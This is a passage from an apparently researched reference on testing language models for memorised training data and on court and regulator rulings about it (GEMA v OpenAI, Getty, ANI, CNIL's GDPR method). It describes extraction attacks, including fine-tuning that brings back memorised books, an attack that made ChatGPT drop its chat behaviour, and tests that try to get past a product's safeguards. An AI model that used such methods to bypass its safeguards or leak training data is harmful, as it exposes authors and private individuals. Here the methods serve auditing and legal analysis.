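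The other check does concern leakage. On average, a summary contained about 20% of its excerpt's content words and 57% of its names. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the researchers found almost no relationship between how much a summary revealed and the length of the longest match, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.08. This is good evidence that leakage does not explain the long passages, but Cooper's objection concerned only short matches, and a test of the longest match for each excerpt reveals little about those.

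Neither check used a book published after the models were trained. The long passages are still strong evidence that the models had memorised parts of many books, and Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. The coverage scores do not show how much of any book the models had memorised. The paper's finding that the three models had memorised the same parts of the same books is also weaker, because the models received the same summaries, and leaked or easily guessed phrases would also have made their scores agree.

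Cooper also disputes that the outputs could replace the books in the market. The covered words are scattered through a vast amount of other text, and picking them out and putting them in order would require a copy of the book, as would writing the summaries. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. In the earlier chatbot study, getting most of a Harry Potter novel in the right order cost less than that.

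### A test with a known false-positive rate

In July 2026, two months before the critique, Cooper and colleagues published a way to turn such a control, or matched comparison, into a formal test. The tester proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test.
2. Choose the controls, which are passages the model cannot have seen. They should come from the same kind of source as the candidates and have the same length and format.
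3. Before looking at any results, fix the prompts, the scoring method and the false-positive rate to accept.
4. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way. A common score is the probability that the model continues a passage correctly.
5. For each candidate, count the controls that scored at least as high, and calculate p = (1 + that count) / (N + 1), where N is the number of controls.
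6. Claim memorisation if p is no greater than the accepted false-positive rate, and otherwise make no claim.

Suppose a tester has 199 controls and three of them score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (1 + 3) / (199 + 1) = 4/200 = 0.02. If the model had never seen the candidate either, the candidate would be one more passage of the same kind as the controls. Its score would be equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top four 2% of the time. The tester can therefore claim memorisation if the accepted false-positive rate is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

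The number of controls limits how strong a claim can be. With 19 controls, a candidate that beats all of them gets p = 1/20 = 0.05, however close the match. A claim at the 1% level needs at least 99 controls, and with exactly 99 the candidate has to beat every one.

A p of 0.02 means that a passage the model had not memorised would produce a result at least this strong about 2% of the time. A lawyer could easily misread it as a 2% chance that the model never memorised the passage. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 passages at the 2% level, and the model has memorised ten of them. Even if all ten pass the test, about 20 of the other 990 will pass by accident, so two thirds of the positive results will be wrong. The 2% error rate applies to each passage separately, so a tester who examines many needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the accepted error rate by the number of passages.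 To keep the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 passages below 5%, each passage would have to pass at 0.001%, which takes at least 99,999 controls. Less strict corrections limit the proportion of claims that are false, rather than the chance of making any false claim.

The test needs no rule against prompts that give away the answer. If a tester asks a model to repeat passages in the prompt, the controls score as high as the candidates, so no candidate passes. The same would happen with plot summaries if they were giving away the matching text.

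### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues used this test in their Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B. The 5,000 candidates came from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ended. The 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was the first 50 tokens of a passage.

When asked for only ten more tokens, the model produced a match for 7.54% of the training passages. The same test also flagged 1.84% of passages the model had never seen, a rate called the false-positive floor. About 24% of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary guessing, but the comparison does not identify which matches were guesses.

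The floor was 0.04% for the standard 50-token continuations, which had given the 0.74% rate. All of that 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain text the model had been trained on.

An exact match is a crude score because it is either present or absent. A tester who has the weights can get a finer score by computing the exact probability of each continuation. Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison with probabilities and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%. After subtracting the expected false positives, they could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token continuations to memorisation but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones, even though the ten-token test had produced ten times as many exact matches.

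A short continuation needs a much higher probability than a long one to count as memorised. At a strict false-positive rate, a ten-token continuation needed a probability above 95%, because the model could complete some unseen phrases almost as confidently. A 50-token continuation needed only about nine in a million, because the model rarely gave 50 tokens of unseen text even that probability.

### Memorised text that nobody can extract

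A publisher usually cares about one book, not a rate across thousands of passages. For that case, Cooper and colleagues took four books from Books3, which Meta had used to train Llama 3.1, and paired each with a book by the same author that came out after the model's training data ended. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold that passages in the older book had to exceed. This gives no false-positive rate, because the tester is not sampling from a larger collection, but it does show the highest score the model reached on the author's unseen prose.

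Before using the newer books, the researchers removed quotations that they had confirmed on the web were older than the cutoff. For example, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had certainly been trained on.

The bars for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, cleared the bar, which is no real evidence of memorisation. The other results do not depend on borderline cases. With the bar set 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still cleared it.

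A probability of 10⁻²¹ is practically zero, but it can still be evidence of memorisation because a typical 50-token passage of unseen prose is far less probable. A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are usually lower in unseen prose. If a passage from an old book is more probable than any passage in the author's new one, the model has probably learned something about that particular passage.

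Most of this text is so improbable that nobody will ever see the model write it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore do not count such text as extractable. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable, or 18.7% if each passage may differ from the original by a few tokens. More than half of the book is memorised but cannot be extracted within that limit.

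A claimant who argues that the weights contain a copy of a work, as in the Munich case on song lyrics, can use the 68.5% figure. One who argues that customers could obtain the text needs the 12.3% figure, and even that applies only to people who can run the model themselves and supply the preceding 50 tokens of the book.

The boundary also moves when a developer changes the model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no chat training, reached 92.0% coverage with passages of up to 2,680 words. Chat training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Five-word matches inflate these percentages, but such large changes are hard to explain by guessing alone.

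### Finding controls for a closed model

As with the prefix test, a passage can fail this test and still be in the model. Another prompt might have produced it, or the threshold might have been too high. A company therefore misuses the result if it presents a failed test as proof that a work is not in its model.

A positive result depends on the controls, and choosing them badly can bias the test in either direction. If some controls are in the training data, they score high and raise the threshold, so the tester claims less memorisation than the evidence would support. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to memorisation, such as unusual names or a more difficult style, the threshold is too low and the tester will claim memorisation where there is none. Opposing experts are likely to argue more about the choice of controls than about the formula.

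Some works have no closely matched control text. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester has to use other recent detective fiction or English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as the report describes the controls and limits its claims accordingly. They did something similar when they applied their highest threshold, 10⁻²¹, to all the books.

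Every step is harder with a closed commercial model because the tester can't see the training data and has to rely on dates. The obvious choice is a novel published after the model's announced cutoff, but parts of it may have appeared online earlier, and nobody outside the company can search the training data for near-copies. When a company releases a model with very recent training data, no suitable novels exist yet, and the company may withdraw the model before enough are published.

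Another approach is to test the same passages on a model that never trained on the book and see whether it completes them equally well. Cooper considers this difficult for books and leading commercial models. A fair comparison needs an equally capable model that has not seen the book, and there may be none for a famous novel.

Commercial interfaces also seldom show the probability that a model assigns to a text chosen by the tester. An outsider then has to count exact matches, and with 1,000 attempts cannot tell a probability of one in a billion from zero. The matched comparison still works with these counts. If a model reproduces a 50-token passage from an old novel but none of 199 passages from new ones, p is 1/200, or 0.5%. However, the outsider cannot measure memorised text that the model almost never produces, which made up most of what the researchers found in *The Da Vinci Code*.

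The company has the weights, the probabilities and the training data, so it could run the full test and confirm that the control passages are new to the model. A regulator with the power to demand such a test could choose the passages and have the company run it, but would still need a way to verify the result.

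## The Munich judgment on song lyrics held in a model

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, could not inspect OpenAI's weights, so it asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of well-known songs, kept the answers and sued over nine of the songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely found for GEMA (case 42 O 14139/24). It held that both ChatGPT's answers and the models behind it contained copies of the lyrics.

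The judgment's finding about the models is unusual. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, but report that American courts have not yet addressed whether a model is itself a copy. If it is, a company may need permission to keep or distribute the model, even if a filter stops every infringing answer.

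### Nine songs and a plain question

The songs included Kristina Bach's recent hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's older "Über den Wolken", and a Christmas song and a birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), GEMA tested GPT-4 and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o. One prompt was a plain request for the chorus of "Atemlos". The models returned the lyrics word for word or with slight changes.

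GEMA avoided two of the problems that make such evidence doubtful. Its prompts contained nothing from a song except the title, so ChatGPT could not have copied the lyrics from them. GEMA had also excluded web search, a detail that later mattered to the judge in the Delhi High Court's *DHC OpenAI v ANI Judgement* (2026).

Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*. Outsiders can seldom prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. The two sides disagreed about what the model had retained from the lyrics.

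### From the answers to the weights

The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Guessing a long passage correctly is almost impossible, but a model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will produce a 50-token chorus about 61% of the time. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

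The accounts of the case mention no matched comparison with songs written after the models' training. One would have strengthened the evidence, but memorisation was still by far the best explanation for long passages, because the parties agreed that the models had been trained on the lyrics, search was excluded, and the prompts gave only the songs' titles.

The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies in the legal sense. It accepted research showing that training text can remain in a model's weights and reappear in its output. European copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court required that a copy be fixed in something physical and that people be able to perceive the work, if necessary with technical help. The weights met the first condition because they reproducibly contained the lyrics, and ChatGPT's interface met the second.

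The court treated the outputs as copies even where ChatGPT had made small changes to the words. It rejected only GEMA's separate claim that attributing altered lyrics to the original authors violated their personality rights.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's most fundamental argument was that its models contain no songs. Training slightly adjusts a huge number of weights, each of which also helps to produce many other texts, and nobody can identify which ones hold "Atemlos". OpenAI said that ChatGPT strings together probable words and doesn't always give the same answer, and that GEMA should have to identify definable data in the model.

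This argument is serious, because if every program that could produce a text contained a copy of it, a program that typed letters at random would contain every book ever written. But GEMA had shown much more than a possibility, since the chatbot returned the lyrics when someone asked for them by title. A compressed file doesn't contain a readable song either, yet few people would say it contains no copy. The comparison is imperfect because a compressed file returns the same song every time, while a chatbot may not. The court did not have to decide how reliably the text has to come back, given the evidence in the Munich case.

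The defence based on text and data mining was arguably stronger. European law lets people copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. It defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations", which sounds a lot like training a language model. A developer might reasonably argue that the exception is of little use if it allows copying for analysis but forbids keeping the result.

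The court divided the process into stages and held that the exception covers collecting texts and converting them into a form that a computer can analyse. It does not cover the copies that training then creates in the model, because those copies do not prepare the material for analysis. A model that can recite a chorus has kept the song itself, which goes beyond extracting information such as how German pop choruses tend to rhyme. The court considered the wording too clear to extend for the sake of innovation. GEMA had also reserved its members' rights, so OpenAI would have faced a second obstacle even if the exception had applied.

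According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced, and that people who put their works online had implicitly agreed to their use in training. The court rejected the consent argument because rights holders had no reason to expect training as a normal use of their work. Meese adds that the lyrics were not freely available online, or at least not with the owners' permission.

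The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it controlled them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* attributes this control to OpenAI's choice of training data and design of the model. The court accepted that responsibility could pass to a user who provoked an output, but held that a simple question does not provoke one. This exception matters to red teams because their prompts may be far from simple. In the book experiments, GPT-4.1 continued the opening of the first Harry Potter book only after 5,179 attempts, and OpenAI could fairly call that output provoked. The objection would be weaker against a claim about the model itself, because an elaborate prompt can still reveal what the weights already contained.

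### An order under appeal

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI also has to pay damages and disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them. A filter could block the lyrics from outputs but would leave them in the weights.

The judgment against OpenAI is not final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, described the appeal as still open on 31 July 2026, and no decision appears to have followed. The same report says GEMA also won in the lower court against the music generator Suno, over six songs including "Mambo No. 5". That judgment is not final either. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using one of them, "Forever Young",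 during development.

### The English court's opposite answer

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The photo agency Getty Images had sued the generator's developer, Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that it took place in Britain. One of its remaining claims was that Stability had brought the model into the country and that the model was an infringing copy.

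The English judge agreed with Getty that an intangible thing, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Training on the photographs had shaped the weights without storing the photographs in them. She rejected Getty's argument that it was enough for Stability to have copied the photographs to make the model.

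The two courts therefore disagree about what the weights contain, and much of that disagreement comes from the evidence. GEMA got the models to output particular lyrics and asked the court to infer that the models contained them. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. The English judge never had to decide what would follow if a plain request had returned one of them nearly unchanged. Image generators can return training images this way, as a version of Stable Diffusion did with the grainy photograph mentioned near the start of this reference.

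The two courts may still disagree on some of the law. The English judge described the weights as the product of learned patterns, while the Munich court held that describing lyrics statistically does not stop them from being copies. A developer could use the English reasoning to argue that weights never store anything, though the judge did not need to decide that.

Getty appealed, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. No judgment appears to have come out yet. The result will leave other questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

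### Text from memory and text from a search

A chatbot can also return an article that its developer never used in training. When web search is on, the software finds relevant pages and adds their text to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the answer copies one of those pages, the copying is not evidence of what the weights contain.

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi and offered nine examples of ChatGPT reproducing its work. Eight involved articles from August and September 2024, and the ninth was a request for the latest news. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in April 2022 and GPT-4o in April 2024. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI a temporary order against OpenAI. He held that the examples could not show memorisation because the articles did not exist when training ended. ChatGPT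 had probably fetched them from the web.

If a model reproduces an article published after its training ended, the text must have come from somewhere other than the weights. An older article may have come from the weights or from a search, because search engines find old pages too. To prove memorisation, a claimant needs text from before the training cutoff and a test with search switched off.

ANI's examples were also weak evidence of copying. In the one its lawyers stressed at the hearing, ANI asked what the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra had told the media about the Pakistani athlete who won gold. ChatGPT answered largely in its own words. ANI then asked it to try to give her exact words, and got part of a quotation with some added commentary. The judge thought the quotation probably belonged to Chopra's mother, not ANI, and noted that the rest of a much longer article was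 missing.

The judge also called ANI's second request adversarial because it contained the word "exactly", and contrasted it with the plain prompts in the Munich case. This distinction is hard to defend, because someone who asks for the chorus of a song also wants the exact words, and researchers usually call a prompt adversarial only if it is designed to manipulate the model or get past a safeguard. ANI would probably have lost this point anyway, since so little of its article appeared in the answer, but the same label could seriously weaken a stronger claim.

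Some of the judge's general evidence that memorisation is rare is also weak. One figure, 0.03%, came from tests on images. Another came from the American authors' case against Meta, in which the experts could get no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from the authors' books. Researchers have since found that Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of those authors. Most such text is too improbable for a user ever to see, so the experts may have been right about what the model would output but missed much of what it contained.

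The Delhi High Court's ruling is provisional. The court called memorisation a disputed question for trial and said nothing in the ruling would affect the final outcome. It also held that storing articles for training, even temporarily, counts as reproduction under Indian law, but that OpenAI's storage was probably fair dealing, which the law permits. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* notes that the judge found only that the retrieval-based answers in this case probably did not infringe copyright, and did not decide whether such answers can infringe in general. ANI appealed, and on 15 September 2026 the court issued notice, which formally calls on the other side to respond (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*).

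Retrieval is also central to the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over answers from the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, published an opinion on 3 November 2026. *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The questions about retrieval are real, because the chatbot presumably used those articles to answer users.

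Szpunar considers retrieval an online use of a press publication, so it can fall under the special right that European law gives press publishers. Whether the temporary copies made during retrieval matter legally depends on the circumstances. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that Google could, on this view, be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. A publisher can therefore have a claim without proving that the model memorised anything, but it must bring the right claim, which ANI had not done.

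The opinion also discusses training, though Szpunar warns that some of his views on it are provisional. It appears to favour applying the mining exception to training, which would help OpenAI in its Munich appeal. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, which usually rules some months later and does not appear to have done so yet. The Munich court saw no need to refer its own questions to the Court of Justice, partly because it expected this case to clarify them. If the Court of Justice agrees that the training questions are hypothetical, it may leave them unanswered.

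### How easily the text comes out

Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, expect American courts to look at what a model can do rather than how it stores information. They read current law to mean that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They offer this as a prediction and call the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses having represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in several of the cases the article discusses, but had no clients as of July 2026.

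Their test could explain why Munich and London reached different results. The model produced the lyrics when GEMA asked for them by title, while Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs. The test would also narrow what counts as a copy. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorised of *The Da Vinci Code* would fail it, because testers could not expect to extract that text in any realistic number of attempts. Extracting the rest may not count as straightforward either, since it can take up to 100,000 attempts and a prompt containing the preceding lines of the book.

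One objection to the test is that it makes a model's legal status depend on things outside the model. ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing until Nasr and colleagues found a way to make it drop its chat behaviour, which raises the question of whether it became a copy on that day. A defender of the test can answer that the text was always easy to extract and nobody had known how. That answer works less well when a company blocks the lyrics with a filter, because they become hard to extract from the chatbot but anyone who obtains the weights can still get them out. A court would have to decide whether to judge the product or the weights, and the same file could be a copy under one approach but not the other.

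### Records that a court can use

For a tester, these disputes come down to four things to write down while the test is running.

| What to record | Detail needed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Every message in order, including requests that failed, and any instructions built into a custom chatbot | The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple; the Delhi judge objected to the word "exactly" |
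| Search | Whether it was on, any links in the answer, when the text was published and when training ended | It separates memory from retrieval |
| The match | The longest unbroken run, any changed words, and the share of the whole work | The Delhi judge compared the answer with the entire article, not just the quoted part |
| The attempts | How many the tester made, how many returned the text, and the model version and settings | OpenAI argued in both cases that answers vary |

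The builder of a custom chatbot, like those GEMA used, can give it instructions and documents that don't appear in the conversation. If these contain the lyrics, the chatbot can repeat them without having memorised them, so a screenshot of the question and answer is not enough to prove memorisation.

Testers should also start each attempt in a new conversation. Otherwise text from one answer can carry over into the next, and ten matches may be one match repeated. A result such as "the full chorus in 9 of 10 new conversations, with search off" is much stronger evidence against the objection that chatbots are unpredictable than a single striking example.

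If search was on during a test, the operator's logs may be the only way to establish whether the software fetched a page. Repeating the test later may not help. For example, OpenAI told the Delhi court that it had blocked ANI's website from ChatGPT's search, so entering ANI's prompts today tests a different system.

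## The French regulator's test for personal data inside a model

GEMA's evidence in Munich was strong partly because a song lyric is too long to match by coincidence. Personal information can be much shorter, such as a name followed by a telephone number or a diagnosis. If a model can reveal such information, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply to the model itself, as well as to the data collection and training that produced it.

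The GDPR protects personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but doesn't cover anonymous information. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the company, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The national authorities agree on how to apply the law through the EDPB, and they had no common position on this question at the time.

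The EDPB replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Models whose purpose is to reproduce personal data, such as a voice generator that imitates a particular person, can never be anonymous. For all other models, the authorities have to decide case by case whether they are anonymous.

The provider of a model that holds personal data must show that it handles the data lawfully, inform the people concerned, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. Businesses that use the model also have duties. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not make it unlawful to run the model afterwards. A company that trained on data it had no right to use therefore has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous.

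### The two-part test

Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

1. that someone could extract, directly from the model, personal data about the people in its training data;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Both must be insignificant for any person whose data the developer used, so a low average leak rate is not enough. A model fails if it readily outputs one private individual's address, even if it reveals nothing about millions of other people.

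The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It refers to a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which treated the risk as insignificant where identifying someone is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. Authorities therefore have to consider what an attack costs, what the attacker must already know, and what technology exists or is being developed. This makes the costs reported in extraction studies legally relevant. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent on extracting ChatGPT's training data would be hard to call disproportionate.

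An authority may also accept lighter testing for a model on a company's internal network than for one that anyone can download, because the internal model faces fewer and better-known attackers. But the authority still has to consider people who were never supposed to get hold of the model.

The company has to supply evidence that its model is anonymous, whereas in a copyright case the claimant normally has to prove that the model contains the work. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documents that the company took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority does not need to extract anyone's data from the model to make that finding.

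### Warning signs

France's data-protection authority, CNIL, turned the Opinion into a working method on 5 January 2026. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) starts with signs that a model may have memorised personal data.

| Where to look | Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Names, faces, voices, addresses or exact birth dates | They identify people directly |
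| Training data | Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorise them first |
| Training data | Exact or near duplicates | Repetition encourages memorisation |
| Model and training | Many weights for the amount of data | The model has room for individual details |
| Model and training | Overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training data | The model has learned particular records as well as general patterns |
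| Model and training | No formal privacy protection, such as differential privacy (explained below) | Nothing limits the influence of one record |
| Model and training | Personal data in fine-tuning | This stage can cause memorisation too |
| Use | The model generates content resembling its training data | Memorised text can come straight out |
| Use | Published attacks on similar models have worked | The same attacks may work again |

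For CNIL, one sign that a model may contain personal data can be enough to make attack tests necessary. Its example is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' medical histories, habits and exposure to air pollution. Some districts have few patients in the data, so those patients' records are unusual, and an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of them has cancer.

The absence of warning signs does not prove that a model is anonymous, and neither does a quick trial in which a few prompts return no training data.

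### A model trained on web text

CNIL gives the example of an organisation that downloads enormous public collections of web text and trains a language model on them unaltered. The sources are so varied that they probably include personal data, nobody has anonymised them, and the model is designed to generate text. CNIL concludes that the organisation must run attack tests.

The example ends there, but the rest of the method shows what the organisation would do next. CNIL lists several kinds of test:

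- regurgitation tests, which prompt the model and look for training data in its answers;
- membership inference, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data;
- exfiltration attacks, which try to get data out;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which work backwards from the model's responses to an approximation of a record, such as a face;
- measurements of how much a model of that design can memorise at all.

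CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. If a simple prompt returns a private person's name and email address, as happened with GPT-2, the model is not anonymous, and the organisation has to record what type of data came out. It can then stop testing and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks to find out how exposed each type is.

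Another of CNIL's examples shows why further testing can be worthwhile. A hospital trains a model on public text, then fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes replace the patients' names. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. If the hospital stops testing there, it has to treat the reports as easy to extract too, but it can justify less drastic safeguards if harder attacks also fail to extract them.

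If the easy attacks find nothing, the organisation still has to try every attack that someone is reasonably likely to use, because resistance to one attack is no evidence of resistance to another.

The fifty-token prefix test is poorly suited to finding personal data, because a telephone number is only a few tokens long. Testers therefore need to accept much shorter matches. A short match can still be good evidence if it is hard to guess. Someone guessing eight unknown digits at random has a one in 100 million chance of being right.

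The provider has to keep the results together with any data-protection impact assessment (or the reasons for not making one), its data-protection officer's advice, the measures it took for each source of data, and the risks that remain. The EDPB also wants to know who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly.

### Filters around the model

Under the Munich judgment, a filter on ChatGPT's answers is not enough. Data-protection law is less strict. CNIL accepts that when a model contains personal data, the product built around it can be protected so well that using the product falls outside the GDPR, although the model itself is still covered.

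The first condition is that no user, however malicious, can reach the model directly or recover it through the product by any means reasonably likely to be used. A company that publishes the model's weights can hardly meet this condition, because anyone can run the model without the filter. CNIL's other measures include restricting access to the product, altering its outputs, encrypting the model and logging its use. Contracts that forbid extraction can support these measures but cannot replace them.

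CNIL requires attack tests in most cases for a model on its own, and in all cases for a product that relies on safeguards around a non-anonymous model. The tests it lists for such a product include attempts to get past the safeguards to the model, which a provider may run. The unreliable refusals in the book experiments suggest that a popular chatbot would struggle to pass.

### A shared set of tests

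Researchers have published privacy attacks for about ten years, but a small company would struggle to run them because the literature is scattered, much of the code works only in a laboratory, and there is no standard way to write the tests. On 26 June 2025, CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a software library for running these tests, at least part of which will be open source. CNIL leads the project and handles the legal work. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital platforms, writes most of the software, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises on attacks, and a publicly funded research project provides the science.

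The partners sought volunteers for trials in early 2026. The call, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), was open to companies, laboratories and public bodies anywhere in the EU, without payment. The partners planned to open the trials with a workshop on 13 April, possibly follow them with deeper tests by the most active participants, and publish the library in the autumn.

Extracting personal data from a model to test it is itself processing of personal data, so the trials raise a legal difficulty. CNIL treats them as scientific research. Each participant must have obtained its model and data lawfully, work in a secure environment, keep a record of what it did, and not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

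### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about records they have seen. The simplest version calculates the probability that the model assigns to a record and guesses "member" if it exceeds a threshold. This fails for stock phrases, which are probable whether or not the model trained on them. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, correct for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning:

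score = log Pr(record | after fine-tuning) − log Pr(record | before fine-tuning)

A stock phrase scores close to zero because both versions assign it a high probability, while a memorised record scores high because only the later version does. Other methods need much more computation because they train several comparison models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the model being tested resembles.

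Knowing that a model was trained on someone's record from a psychiatric clinic or a dating service reveals something about that person, even if the model never outputs any of the record. However, *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier findings that tests for whether a record was used in training are largely ineffective on large language models. Many apparent successes came from other differences between the records used in training and those left out, such as subject or date.

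### Planted test records

An auditor can avoid that problem by planting artificial records, called canaries. The auditor writes, say, 1,000 of them, adds a random half to the training data and holds back the rest. Because the split is random, the two halves are matched, so if a membership test can tell them apart after training, the model must have retained something about the half it was trained on.

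Developers who used canaries usually reported little memorisation, while outside researchers kept extracting text from their models. Panda and colleagues thought the canaries were too hard to memorise. Instead of ending each canary with randomly chosen tokens, a common design, they used a single token that occurred nowhere else in the training data. They fine-tuned ten small models on conversations in which people describe themselves. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, the membership test detected 49.6% of the new canaries and 4.2% of the random ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they trained the model to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, the figures fell to 13.2% and 0.8%.

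On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the new canaries did worse than the random ones, at 28.2% against 44.2%. Faster training raised the new canaries' figure to 54.6% but made the model slightly worse at predicting text. A company could get a falsely reassuring result by choosing a weak canary, so an auditor should try several designs.

### What an alarm means for one person

A test with these error rates can be useful for measuring a model but still unreliable for judging a particular record. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether a model was trained on their data, and it was trained on the data of only 100 of them. The test correctly flags about 50 of those 100, but it also flags 99 of the other 9,900 (1%), so about two thirds of the people it flags are false alarms.

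| | 100 of 10,000 records are members | 5,000 of 10,000 records are members |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 50 | 2,480 |
| False alarms | 99 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 33% | About 98% |

The second column resembles an audit with canaries, where half the records are members and the auditor knows which half, so false alarms don't mislead anyone. If the detection rate were 4.2%, as it was for the older canaries, the first column would contain about four true alarms and still 99 false ones.

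A regulator can therefore use the result as evidence about the model, but an alarm doesn't prove that the company trained on a complainant's record. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms in the first column, but the stricter threshold would miss more records that were in the training data.

### Planted records and real people

The 49.6% also applies only to canaries, which are records built for easy detection. Each ends with a token that exists nowhere else, unlike any real patient's file. The two-part test partly justifies using such extreme records because it protects even the most exposed person, but a company can fairly object that no real person is that exposed.

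Mitchell and colleagues, at Google Research, write that unusual canaries give a stronger signal and come closer to the worst case, but that canaries resembling real records do more to reassure users that data like theirs is safe. A canary can also be so strange that a model barely learns it during light fine-tuning, which makes the model look safer than it is.

They solve this by having a language model write the canaries with the randomness turned up, so that they read like odd but recognisable documents. They tested this with Google's Gemma 3 12B and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, planting 3,000 canaries and holding back another 3,000. They report that these canaries gave clearly stronger signals than earlier designs. Because the canaries are fictional, the auditor can read them freely and plant one many times to imitate a person whose details recur in the data.

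Someone has to plant canaries before training, so a regulator that arrives later can't use them. It has to either rely on the company's own audit or test real records, which give researchers weaker results.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model. Imagine training twice, once on a dataset D and once on D′, which is the same except for one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

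Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

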